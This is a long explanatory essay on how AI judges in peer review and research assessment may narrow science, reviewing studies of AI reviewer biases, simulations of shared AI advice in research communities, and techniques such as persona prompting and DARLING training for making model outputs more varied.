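Gusev counted repeated criticisms in ICML reviews and found that overlap rose among accepted papers in 2026, the first year after a complete ban on LLMs ended. The rise could reflect the new rules, better chatbots or a change in the papers. The organisers randomly assigned which papers stayed under a ban, so measuring overlap separately for those 1,686 papers and the 15,191 others would help to separate the effect of the rules from the other possible causes.

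## What kinds of research do AI judges reward?

Judges decide which research reaches other people, so published research could narrow even if no two researchers had the same idea. Suppose a journal receives 800 survey studies and 200 interview studies of equal quality, with scores that follow the same bell curve. If it accepts the top quarter, it publishes 200 survey studies and 50 interview studies. Suppose instead that its judge marks interview studies down by half a standard deviation. With the same cut-off, the journal accepts only 24 of them, and their share of published papers falls from 20% to 11%. At a journal that accepts one paper in 20, their share would fall to about 7%, because the same bias has a larger effect when fewer papers are accepted.

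Human judges can have this bias too, but an author who suspects it at one journal can submit the paper to another. If every journal used the same AI judge, the paper would face the same penalty everywhere.

### Papers that models wrote

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which AI agents both wrote and reviewed papers. They took 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and had an AI agent write competing papers from the same keywords. The agent wrote up results it had predicted, without running any experiments. A second agent played the reviewers, the authors replying to them and the committee chair, and accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

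| Outcome | Human papers | LLM papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |
| Scored higher than a rival on the same topic | 26% | 66% |

So the AI judge preferred papers whose results nobody had obtained. People did not share this preference. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human assessors chose the human paper 56.7% of the time and the LLM paper 33.3%. This sample is small and includes only extreme cases, so it can't show how much people and the AI judge would disagree about a typical pair.

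DeepSeek models did both the writing and the reviewing, but the pattern also appeared when GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 did the reviewing, so it is probably not just a model scoring its own work higher. Style seems to explain much of it. When an LLM polished 40% of the text in human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, nearly as much as the original gap between human and LLM papers.

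Another of the team's results might favour some topics over others, which a preference for polished prose doesn't do by itself. Among the human papers, those with more negative keywords in their abstracts scored lower, and the low-scoring papers were disproportionately about subjects such as bias, risk, attacks and limitations. After five rounds of revision guided by AI reviews, about 5% of the human papers still had not passed, while every LLM paper had passed by the third round. ICLR's real reviewers had given those remaining human papers about 5 out of 10, and the conference had accepted one of them.

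The judge may have marked papers down for a negative tone rather than for their subjects. Among the LLM papers, those with more negative keywords scored higher, and they kept an upbeat tone throughout. The judge may therefore give a lower score to "chatbots fail in these ways" than to "our method makes chatbots fail less". An author can change the tone by rewording the abstract, but if the judge marks down critical research however it is worded, the author would have to study something else. Counting keywords can't separate these two explanations, and 5% of 100 papers is only five papers. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

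### What AI reviewers notice

In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, the study Gusev cites on appendices, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review 800 papers from four conferences. For papers submitted to ICLR 2027, the models drew an average of 62.0% of their criticisms at least partly from the appendix, where authors put extra experiments and technical details. In human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, the figure was 8.4%.

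Most of these AI criticisms compare the appendix with the main text. For example, one might be that an equation doesn't match the settings listed 20 pages later. Only 14.2% of the AI criticisms came from the appendix alone, compared with 4.4% of the human ones. The papers differed too, since Ghosh and colleagues required an appendix of at least 15 pages for the AI reviews but only 10 for the human ones. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the older GPT-5 took less than 30% of its criticisms from the appendices of the same recent papers.

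The criticisms that drew on the appendix also had different subjects.

| Subject of the criticism | Human reviewers | LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methodology | 35.7% | 54.0% |
| Analysis | 13.5% | 25.2% |
| Results | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Presentation | 32.2% | 2.1% |
| Core idea | 1.7% | 1.4% |

In the rest of the paper, people concentrated on the first five pages, where authors explain the problem and why it matters. The models almost never criticised those pages and instead repeatedly asked for more runs, significance tests and confidence intervals.

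A judge with these habits would probably favor a careful answer to a dull question over a rough first attempt at an important one. This is an inference, because Ghosh and colleagues did not examine scores or check which criticisms were correct. Catching a real error on page 25 is useful, but an author who documents every setting gives the model more to criticize than one who leaves the details out. This gives authors an incentive to document less.

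### Telling good papers from outstanding ones

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models score 300 ICLR papers, of which 100 had been accepted as talks, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. ICLR presents most of its accepted papers as posters and gives a small number a talk, which it calls an oral. They chose papers on similar topics and first removed any sign of the decision.

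| Median rating | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human reviewers | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Every model gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones, but none rated the oral papers clearly above the posters. Unlike the human reviewers, the models never used the top or bottom of the scale. Complaints about missing comparisons with existing methods were more common in the models' reviews, while complaints about the amount of computation required were more common in the human reviews.

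A funder that used such a judge to cut 300 proposals to 200 might do reasonably well. If the funder then used it to pick the best 20, the choice could depend on whatever else affects the score, such as prose style.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Each human figure averages several reviewers' ratings, which allows values such as 5.33, whereas each model gave one rating in steps of two. ICLR also used the human ratings to decide which papers would get a talk, so they were bound to match the decisions. The human reviewers also may not have been recognising excellence. Baumann and colleagues mention a study of NeurIPS in which reviewers' scores for accepted papers did not correlate with the papers' later citations.

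### Research that the tests leave out

The tests so far all use papers from computing conferences, several of which publish their reviews. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* cites a survey of the field that describes peer-review data as scarce and concentrated in computer science. An AI judge could consistently undervalue ethnography, philosophical argument or work in Portuguese, and these tests would not reveal it.

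In management research, *More Versus Better* (2026), a report by the AI task force of the journal *Organization Science*, found that AI-generated writing in reviews covered a narrower range of topics than human writing. This finding is about the review comments, not which papers the journal accepted.

In the Times Higher Education article *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, a journal editor describes a manuscript with convincing robustness checks but a doubtful theoretical foundation. The editor looked for reviewers who knew the theory. A model that mainly generates requests for more checks would have been a poor choice, since the checks were the manuscript's strongest part.

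Researchers could test an AI judge's preferences directly by giving it pairs of papers that differ in only one respect. They could submit the same article in English and in Portuguese, or two reports of the same finding about patients, one based on interviews and the other on a questionnaire. Comparing languages is easy, but comparing methods is harder because interviews and questionnaires rarely support exactly the same claims.

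### The case for AI judges

Human reviewers would be easy to improve on in some respects. King and Worthington list evidence that they often disagree with one another, miss major errors, are biased by authors' characteristics, topics and methods, and resist unorthodox findings. A model that reads every page might judge an unknown author's strange idea more fairly than a human reviewer would.

To compare the two, King and Worthington used rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before the authors submit them to a journal. Its reviews should be better than most, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. The experiment covered 134 human reviews of 124 papers, which ranged from statistical studies and formal models to purely qualitative work. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews without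 being told who had written each one.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the AI review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, both overall and in every area of reviewing. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. Former journal editors who judged a sample also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

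Other comparisons support this. King and Worthington describe a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria. The AAAI-26 conference added AI reviews to the human ones and surveyed participants about them. Baumann and colleagues report that participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves.

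Another advantage of an AI judge is that people can test it before they use it. A journal could swap the author's university on a thousand manuscripts and see whether the scores change. Its human reviewers would notice if it tried this on them.

### Good advice and good selection

The most obvious objection to King and Worthington's experiment is that one AI model judged another's work. They anticipated this, so they used models from different companies, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. These steps deal with style and false claims, but less well with shared standards. If Claude and GPT both treat requests for more statistical checks as a mark of a good review, GPT will prefer Claude's reviews regardless of wording.

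The editors' verdicts are better evidence, but Heng Li (2026), a critic of AI reviewing, objects in *Is AI review better than human review?* that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. Li looked for studies in which authors or reviewers did the judging and found only a handful. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The AAAI-26 authors preferred AI reviews in more categories, but their main complaints about them were weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and wordiness. Unlike authors at most journals, they also did not have to answer every criticism the AI made. Authors may also favour whichever review asks them to do less.

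Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers in *Nature* journals. The AI models made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant. This seems to conflict with King and Worthington's error rates, but the models Kim, Yoon and colleagues tested were older, and the top-rated reviewer is a harder standard than the average one.

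The experiment compared reviewers' advice, and that fact matters more for epistemic diversity. RapidPeer tells its reviewers not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) calls the result a limited demonstration that AI can help improve papers, and argues that publishing decisions still need an accountable editor and human reviewers whom the editor trusts. Authors can ignore bad advice but not a rejection, so a model that gives excellent advice could still keep out the same kind of paper every time if it decided what to publish. King and Worthington say that they did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewing.

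Baumann and colleagues respond to the claim that AI is less biased than people by saying that models are more likely to have the same biases as one another. This is a good reply to complaints that human reviewers are inconsistent, but a weaker one if most human reviewers share a resistance to unorthodox findings.

### Should AI assess a whole country's research?

The stakes are higher when there is only one assessor. An author rejected by one journal can submit to another, but UK universities have no alternative to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades the work of every university that takes part. The team running the next round says the results inform how about £2 billion in public funding is allocated each year (REF 2029, 2026).

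The last REF round, in 2021, required panels to read more than 185,000 pieces of research and cost an estimated £471 million, so it is easy to see why AI appeals. Four writers disagreed about using it in Times Higher Education's *Could generative AI improve the REF?* (2025). Caroline Clewley and Lee Clewley proposed one audited AI platform for all universities, which would gather data and run checks while people judged originality, significance and rigour. They argued that otherwise each university would adopt its own tools, and richer universities would do it better.

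James Loxley, a literature professor, thought AI should do none of the judging. Caroline Ball, a librarian, worried that a model trained on existing literature could mistake new topics for unimportant ones, because they have few precedents there. She also expected AI to suit science and engineering better than the humanities or interdisciplinary work. The tests on computing papers can't confirm or refute these predictions.

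Panels of human experts will judge the 2029 round, using criteria in the final rules published on 11 November 2026. All four main panels have agreed shared definitions of quality for the first time, so some standardising is happening without AI. On 2 December, in Times Higher Education's *REF ‘not the place’ to experiment with AI assessment* (2026), Catriona Firth of Research England, one of the funders that run the REF, said the exercise is "not the place to experiment" with AI tools because so much money is at stake. Firth added that, even for the round after 2029, the funders would not adopt anything radically different until they had tested it.

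### Writing for a known judge

The Clewleys' platform would also let universities test their submissions in advance. This would reduce the demand for unofficial tools, but it would give every university the same judge to write for.

To test what can happen when authors write for an AI judge, Baumann and colleagues had LLMs rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers an average of 0.45 points higher on a ten-point scale, and scores rose for nearly every combination of rewriting model, reviewing model and instructions. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words such as "may" and more emphatic ones such as "robust". Some also contained new interpretations that the experiments did not support.

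The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average cosine similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose by 6.5%, from 0.497 to 0.529. The topics and experiments had not changed, so the papers mostly converged in wording and presentation.

Research could become even more alike if authors keep responding to the same AI judge. Suppose a team that interviewed 40 patients about their blood-pressure tablets shows its draft to a popular model and gets feedback recommending a larger sample and confidence intervals. The team can add a paragraph explaining why interviews don't need them, which changes only the wording. It can also add a questionnaire, which changes the method, or use pharmacy records for its next project. If papers based on records are then accepted more easily, new researchers will notice and copy them, and later models will be trained on a literature that contains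 more of them.

Authors have always tried to please reviewers, but they seldom know who the reviewers will be, and different reviewers may prefer different things. But anyone can consult a public AI model as often as they like before submitting, and Baumann and colleagues' rewrites cost about 25 cents a paper. Their test can't show whether authors would also change their methods or topics, because the research was already finished.

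Revising a paper in response to an AI judge can also make it better. In Li, Gu and colleagues' simulation, people checked 174 problems that the AI reviewers had raised and that rewriting could fix. They found that the revisions had made improvements on 81 of them. The harm comes from changes that raise a paper's score without improving the paper.

*Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes that people judge from a 1,500-word brief whether research is worth pursuing, while models verify the evidence in an appendix of unlimited length. This split roughly matches what each seems to detect. It might encourage authors to write seductive briefs, though their papers would still have to pass the models' check.

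Conferences could instead keep their AI judge secret, so that authors have no fixed target to write for. But Baumann and colleagues want organisers to publish the model and its instructions so that outsiders can look for biases. Researchers could then test whether the judge undervalues interviews, and every author could use the same information to find out what kinds of papers it scores highly.

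## When does shared AI advice help a community, and when does it harm it?

Authors who revise their papers for the same AI judge take the same advice, as do teams that ask the same model how to run a study. Good advice is worth spreading, but it can also lead researchers to stop searching too early, or suit some teams and not others. Nobody has tested this by giving advice to some whole fields and withholding it from others, so most of what we know about when shared advice helps or harms comes from simulations.

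### Research strategies as a landscape

In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin use an NK landscape, a type of model from theoretical biology. In this model, a research strategy is a row of N yes-or-no choices. Each choice contributes a value between 0 and 1, which depends on that choice and K others. The strategy's score is the average of the N values.

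If K is 0, the landscape has a single peak, so a team that improves each choice separately will eventually reach the best strategy. Li and colleagues, who compared people's and models' theories, think this is roughly true of some problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. As K rises, a change that helps one team can hurt another.

Suppose teams studying why patients stop taking their blood-pressure tablets must make three choices. They can use interviews or pharmacy records, analyse them by hand or with software, and keep the full detail or reduce each patient to a few numbers. N is 3, and K is 2 because the value of each choice depends on both of the others. The values in the table are invented.

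| Strategy | Source | Analysis | Format | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records, software, numbers | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interviews, by hand, full detail | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Interviews, software, numbers | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Interviews, software, full detail | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Interviews, by hand, numbers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

An AI tool can advise on analysis and format but not on the source. It finds the best team, which uses records, and recommends that team's software and numbers to everyone. If the interview team in the second row follows this advice, its score falls from 0.70 to 0.30, because a few numbers from each of 40 patients give the software little data to analyze and leave out the toilet breaks. If K were 0, software and numbers would be worth 0.90 each to any team, and the same advice would raise the interview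 team's score to 0.87.

Teams can also get stuck on a local peak, a point that scores higher than every option one change away but is not the highest overall. Suppose the interview team switches to software, keeps the full detail and reaches 0.75. If records in full detail would score only 0.60, no single change would improve on 0.75, although changing both the source and the format would bring the team to 0.90.

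### How the simulation works

Fazelpour and colleagues simulated 100 agents, each representing a research team, with 20 choices to make. That allows just over a million strategies. Ten of the choices are computational, and the AI can advise only on those. Each agent has the expertise to change some of the choices, usually ten, on its own.

In each round, an agent makes one of three moves. In 10% of rounds it copies the strategy of its best neighbour in a network. In the rest it either asks the AI or changes one choice at random within its own expertise. If the AI use rate is 25%, an agent therefore copies in 10% of rounds, asks the AI in 22.5% and explores alone in 67.5%. It keeps a new strategy only if the score improves, but it uses up the round either way. In this simulation, the interview team would reject the bad advice and lose only that round.

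They also varied modularity, which is how cleanly the problem divides into a computational half and a non-computational half. In their main runs K is 9, so each choice's value depends on ten choices, including itself. At a modularity of 0.8, an average of eight of those ten are in the same half. At 1, the two halves are separate problems. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with communities that had no AI.

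### What uniform advice did

The first AI gave every agent the computational choices of whichever agent currently had the highest score. This advice reliably raised the community's final average score when modularity was at least 0.8 and agents used the AI at low to moderate rates. When modularity was 0.7 or below, the advice made little difference at best, and it harmed the community when agents used the AI heavily.

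Uniform advice also reduced transient diversity by 25% on average. To measure this, Fazelpour and colleagues counted how many choices each pair of agents differed on in each round, averaged over all pairs, and added up the averages from every round. A community whose agents differ on eight choices for 12 rounds and then agree scores 96. If they agree after nine rounds instead, it scores 72, or 25% less, although it was just as varied while searching. A fall in this measure can therefore mean that a community found its answer sooner. Uniform advice reduced diversity most when modularity was high, which is also when it helped most.

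An experiment with real people shows the value of tracking scores as well as diversity. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes a word-guessing game in which 86% of the guesses per game were different words when people played alone, 58% when people and AI played in mixed groups, and 37% when only AI played. The mixed groups' guesses became less varied over time, probably because the players were getting closer to the target. The AI-only groups kept to a narrow range of words even though their scores stayed low.

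Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. One is premature convergence. If many agents copy the current leader's computational choices, the community can settle on a local peak before anyone finds a higher one, much as Zollman's well-connected researchers gave up on the better treatment too soon. This probably explains why the benefits shrank with heavier use even when the problem divided cleanly.

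The other is advice that doesn't fit. When modularity is low, agents often reject the leader's choices because their own other choices differ from the leader's, as in the interview example. Each rejection uses up a round in which the agent could have tried something of its own. The community then develops fewer new practices, so agents have less to learn from one another. This kind of narrowing can happen even if nobody follows the AI's advice.

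Uniform AI advice had worse long-term effects on more capable communities. Early gains were large whether agents could change five choices on their own or 15. Agents with five kept a small benefit at the end because the AI helped with choices they couldn't explore themselves. For agents with 15, the early gains often turned into losses. In a trial that stopped after the first tenth of the rounds, the tool would have looked beneficial for both groups.

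### Does the advice need to vary, or to fit?

If everyone gets the same advice, an obvious remedy is to vary it. The second AI picked an agent at random from the top 10% and passed on that agent's computational choices. The third personalised its advice, recommending the single computational change that would most improve the asking agent's strategy.

| Problem | Randomised advice | Personalised advice |
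| --- | --- | --- |
| Halves closely linked | Ineffective, or harmful with heavy use | Substantial gains |
| Halves fully separate | Gains that last even with heavy use | Gains, but slightly smaller |

Randomising fails on closely linked problems because it only changes which unsuitable advice an agent gets. In the tablet example, the second-best team may also use records, and its choices would suit the interview team no better than the leader's. The personalised AI would compare the interview team's two possible changes and recommend software, because software leads to 0.75 and numbers to 0.50. It would give a records team different advice, so personalisation also preserves variety. At lower use rates, diversity stayed about as high as without AI or rose slightly.

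When the halves are fully separate, a good set of computational choices works for everyone, so fit matters less. Randomising then keeps several good sets in use, which prevents agents from converging too early. The personalised AI does slightly worse here because it leads each agent up the nearest peak, which may not be a high one. An AI that can recommend two changes at once does better. Communities also gain more from personalised advice when most of each agent's own expertise is in the ten choices that the AI cannot advise on.

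The uniform and personalised AIs differ in several ways, so Fazelpour and colleagues built another AI to find out which difference matters. Like the uniform AI, it passed on all ten computational choices of an existing agent, but it picked the agent whose choices would work best for the agent asking. It did much better than the uniform AI, which is good evidence that how well the advice fits the agent receiving it is the difference that matters.

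Users can judge whether advice fits them instead of leaving that to the AI. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) includes a separate simulation of 100 firms with 48 choices each. Some firms copied part of the strategy of the best firm they could see. Others compared up to ten practices from a shared catalogue of those common among leading firms and adopted the one that would work best for them. Over the second half of the simulation, the share of distinct strategies fell by 14 percentage points with copying and by 6 with the catalogue. The two arrangements differ in more than who judges fit, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of that difference.

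Almirall and Tucci also found that catalogues based on randomly chosen firms were about as useful as those based on the leaders. Being able to compare ten practices instead of one mattered more than which firms the practices came from. If this applies to research, a tool that offered ten decent methods could help a field more than one that always named the best method, provided researchers could tell which one suited them.

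### When AI also makes errors more alike

The agents in that first simulation always know how good a strategy is. Bao and colleagues, who surveyed scientists about AI-generated hypotheses, built a model in which a whole field can be wrong without knowing it. Many studies estimate the size of the same effect, and the field averages their results. If one study's error has variance 1, the squared error of the average is:

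error = *B*² + ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*

Here *n* is the number of studies, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and *B* is a bias they all share. The last two terms are the formula for averaging reviewers with correlated errors, so adding studies shrinks only the last term.

In the model, AI increases the number of studies per question, the correlation between them and their shared bias. A field without AI has three studies per question, a correlation of 0.01 and no shared bias, so its error is 0.01 + 0.99/3 = 0.34. A fully automated field has 30 studies per question, a correlation of 0.20 and a shared bias of 0.10, so its error is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.80/30 ≈ 0.24. Bao and colleagues define net knowledge as 1 minus the error, which gives 0.66 without AI and 0.76 with full automation. At these values, the additional studies reduce the error by more than the higher correlation and shared bias increase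 it.

Unpublished null results reverse this, because they make the published average too high, and running more studies doesn't correct it. In the model, any estimate below zero counts as a null result. The assumed share of these that goes unpublished is 90% without AI and 98% with full automation. The distortion is worst for small effects. When 98% of null results go unpublished, the average is too high by 0.77 times a single study's typical error if the true effect is zero, but by only 0.05 times that error if the true effect is twice the error.

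Suppressing null results lowers the score for full automation from 0.76, for a field that publishes every null result, to the 0.47 mentioned earlier. AI's additional suppression accounts for 0.06 of that 0.29 drop, because a fully automated field that suppressed null results only as often as people do in the model would score 0.53. The same formulas give about 0.50 for a field with no AI, so full automation is only slightly worse than none.

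A mixture of human and AI work does better than all-human or all-AI work. The first extra studies remove a lot of random error, but later ones remove less, while shared errors keep growing. Fields that already have many studies should therefore use less AI. With a correlation of 0.01, going from three studies to six lowers the error by 0.165, while going from 100 to 200 lowers it by only 0.005.

### How far can we trust these models?

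In both simulations, AI helps up to a point and then does harm, and communities with more of their own resources gain less from it. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both teams built in a benefit of AI and a harm that grows with use. Neither team fitted its model to a real field. Bao and colleagues also define null results unusually, leaving out small positive estimates that could easily be due to chance, which count as null results in practice.

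The personalised AI is highly idealised because it knows all 20 of a team's choices and exactly what each change would do. A real tool would have to learn about a team from what its members write down, and the interviewers may never have written down that patients only mention the drawer once the recorder is off. Fazelpour and colleagues tested an AI that sometimes recommended a random change instead of the best one, and it did only slightly worse. But random mistakes are easy to reject when agents know the score of every strategy. The model also leaves out the risk that personalised advice confirms what people already believe, and Fazelpour and colleagues warn against reading the results as an endorsement.

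Bad advice probably does more harm in reality than in this model. An interview team might adopt the software and numbers, publish the results and learn years later that it had missed the cause. Personalised advice that is wrong in a way the team can't detect could do more damage than uniform advice that obviously doesn't fit.

The uniform AI is unrealistic too, because it always identifies the best team. Language models tend to give common answers, which may not be the best ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups do better when members follow the most common solution, while less connected groups do better when members copy the best one. So a simulated chatbot that recommended the most common practice might have different effects.

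Both simulations also keep AI's abilities fixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Gans in which those abilities vary. In these models, limited AI makes work in familiar areas easier, so scientists do more incremental research, and only sufficiently capable AI leads them towards more novel work. If that is right, evidence about this year's tools could mislead us about the effects of later ones.

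### What would a field have to measure?

A field would first need to know whether advice that works for one team works for others. It could choose teams at random, give them the same recommended analysis and compare the changes in accuracy across study designs. If the analysis improved accuracy by ten points for teams using records and nine for teams using interviews, its benefit would depend little on study design, and shared advice would be fairly safe. If it raised accuracy by ten points for the first group and lowered it by 15 for the second, the advice would need to fit each team. Letting teams choose whether to adopt the analysis would hide this difference, because the teams it suits would be more likely to adopt it.

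The field would also need to know how often researchers rely on AI for such decisions, and how many of the alternatives they could explore without it. It would then have to track both the variety of methods and the quality of results for long enough to see whether early gains last. Measuring quality is necessary because methods can become less varied either when researchers have found a good answer or when they have stopped looking for one.

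Small losses of variety at first don't mean that later losses will be small. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for how diversity changes with the share *x* of people who use an AI tool:

diversity = (1 − *x*)² *H* + *x*² *A* + 2*x*(1 − *x*) *D*

*H* is the average difference between two pieces of work made without the tool, *A* is the average difference between two made with it, and *D* is the average difference between one made with it and one made without it. Suppose *H* is 0.60, *A* is 0.30 and *D* is 0.65.

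| Share of people using the tool | Diversity |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

The first quarter of adopters causes no loss because their work, though repetitive, differs from everyone else's, but the last quarter causes a loss of 0.15. Researchers who checked at 25% adoption would find no problem, but they could predict the later loss if they also measured *A* and *D*.

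Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and imaginative scientific hypotheses from people recruited online, with and without AI help. One version of the formula predicted diversity from adoption alone. Another also used how varied the AI's own answers were, how much they differed from people's, and how strongly they influenced the final work. On AI tools left out of the fitting, the second version had about half the error of the first. But the participants were not working scientists, and the researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers produced with and without AI. In a real field, people also read and copy one another's work, so *H* could fall as well.

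To find out whether Bao and colleagues' model applies, a field would need to measure errors and missing results. It could plant effects of known size in datasets, give the datasets to teams working with and without AI, and check whether the teams using AI make the same mistakes as one another. It could also compare the studies researchers preregister with those they later publish, to see whether null results go unpublished more often when researchers use AI.

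Counting how many laboratories use a method would not be enough. When Almirall and Tucci changed which strategies worked halfway through their simulation, fewer than one in 12 of the practices in the shared catalogue lost the support that kept them in it. But the differences in the practices' value to a given firm shrank by more than 40%, and those differences are what make comparing practices worthwhile.

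## Can AI tools be built to preserve diversity?

Developers and users can make an AI tool's answers more varied in several ways, some of which take only an extra sentence in the prompt. It is harder to make sure that the extra answers are worth having and that different researchers receive different ones.

Suppose a hundred teams each ask a model why teenagers sleep badly, and they all get the answer "phones". The teams then ask for five explanations instead, and they all get the same list: phones, early school starts, anxiety, noisy housing and caffeine. Each team now sees more variety, but if every team studies the first item, the field is as narrow as before. If each team picks an item at random, about 20 teams will study each explanation. That is an improvement, but no team will study an explanation that isn't on the list.

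### Asking for more varied answers

The easiest remedy is to ask a model for several answers at once. Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, found that both this and asking for answers one at a time, with the earlier ones visible to the model, gave more variety than separate requests, at comparable quality. But the benefit can run out. Si and colleagues' model kept repeating itself even with earlier ideas in the prompt.

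In a variation called verbalized sampling, the user also asks the model to estimate the probability of each answer. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) gives an example prompt. According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling works about as well as, or slightly worse than, just asking for all the answers at once.

In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had three models write slogans, very short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, 150 answers at a time. Asking for an answer that would stand out from other likely answers raised the average distance between answers (1 minus their cosine similarity) by 0.04 to 0.06. The gain grew to 0.13 to 0.25 when the model also first named five broad directions and wrote 30 answers in each. Seven or eight of these answers were spread as evenly across topics as 150 ordinary ones.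 Automatic quality scores did not fall, but no people rated the answers. The model also named only one set of directions per batch, so the experiment can't show whether a hundred users would each get a different set.

Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, measured variety within a conversation separately from variety between conversations. They asked 99 people for ten fitness product ideas each, and asked GPT-4o for ten in each of 99 sessions. They sorted every idea by area of fitness, the need it met and the form it took. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories and the model's covered 89.

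Within a session, the model explored as well as a person did, with both adding about one new category per idea. But the model's sessions all started with similar ideas. Each idea has three categories, so ten identical first ideas would cover three. On average, the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models haven't solved the problem, at least on this task.

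Giving each GPT-4o session a randomly chosen persona, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, raised the total to 208 combinations, the same as for people. With personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs, the total was only 164. But each persona tended to keep the model on one theme. Deng and colleagues countered this by having the model write short titles, revise them to be more different, and then expand them. With both changes, the model's ideas were more varied than people's.

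A scientist could give the model their own background instead of an invented one, but this may not be enough to keep ideas diverse. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* tested this by generating research ideas for 95 AI researchers. The average similarity between an idea and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 when the model was given only a biography and paper titles, and 0.706 when it was given a detailed profile. Researchers in one subfield have much more in common than a politician and a chemist, so the model's ideas can suit each researcher and still be alike.

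### Rewarding variety during training

Developers can also change what they reward in training, so that someone who types a plain question gets a less predictable answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, call their method for this DARLING. The model writes a batch of answers to one prompt. One program scores their quality, and another decides which of them mean the same thing. Each answer then earns:

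reward = quality × share of the other answers that it differs from

The table applies this to four answers about teenagers' sleep, with invented quality scores. The last two columns compare each answer with the batch average.

| Answer | Quality | Differs from | DARLING reward | Quality alone, against average | DARLING, against average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phones | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
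| Phones, reworded | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Early school starts | 0.7 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Phases of the moon | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding quality alone favors the phone answer most, while DARLING most favors the answer about early school starts. The moon answer scores poorly under both, because DARLING multiplies difference by quality, so a bad answer can't score well just by being different. The method also changes which set of answers scores best. On quality alone, four versions of the phone answer would total 3.6 and this batch would total 2.6. Under DARLING, the four phone answers would total 0 because none differs from the others, and this batch would total 2.0.

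Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a small Llama model this way on 10,000 prompts. On a test of how varied a model's answers are, the original model averaged 5.28 distinct answers per prompt. Training for quality alone reduced this to 2.08, while DARLING raised it slightly, to 5.49. DARLING also improved quality, winning 55% of comparisons on a standard test judged by GPT-4o, compared with 49% for the quality-only version.

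The answers in a batch are separate attempts at the same prompt, much like the answers eight strangers would get if they each asked the same question. DARLING therefore addresses variety between different users' answers, which asking for a longer list does not. But it can only reward answers that the model already produces. An explanation that comes up once in a thousand answers would appear in fewer than 1% of batches of eight, so training would rarely reinforce it.

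### Useful variety and noise

A research idea can be unlike anything in the literature and still not be worth funding, such as a study of whether teenagers sleep worse in even-numbered houses. Developers can produce this kind of variety by raising a model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, raising it did not close the gap in variety between AI and people. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) warns that a raw count of different answers is misleading when many of them are poor. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that further training can make a model's answers either more or less varied, so developers need some idea of how much variety they want.

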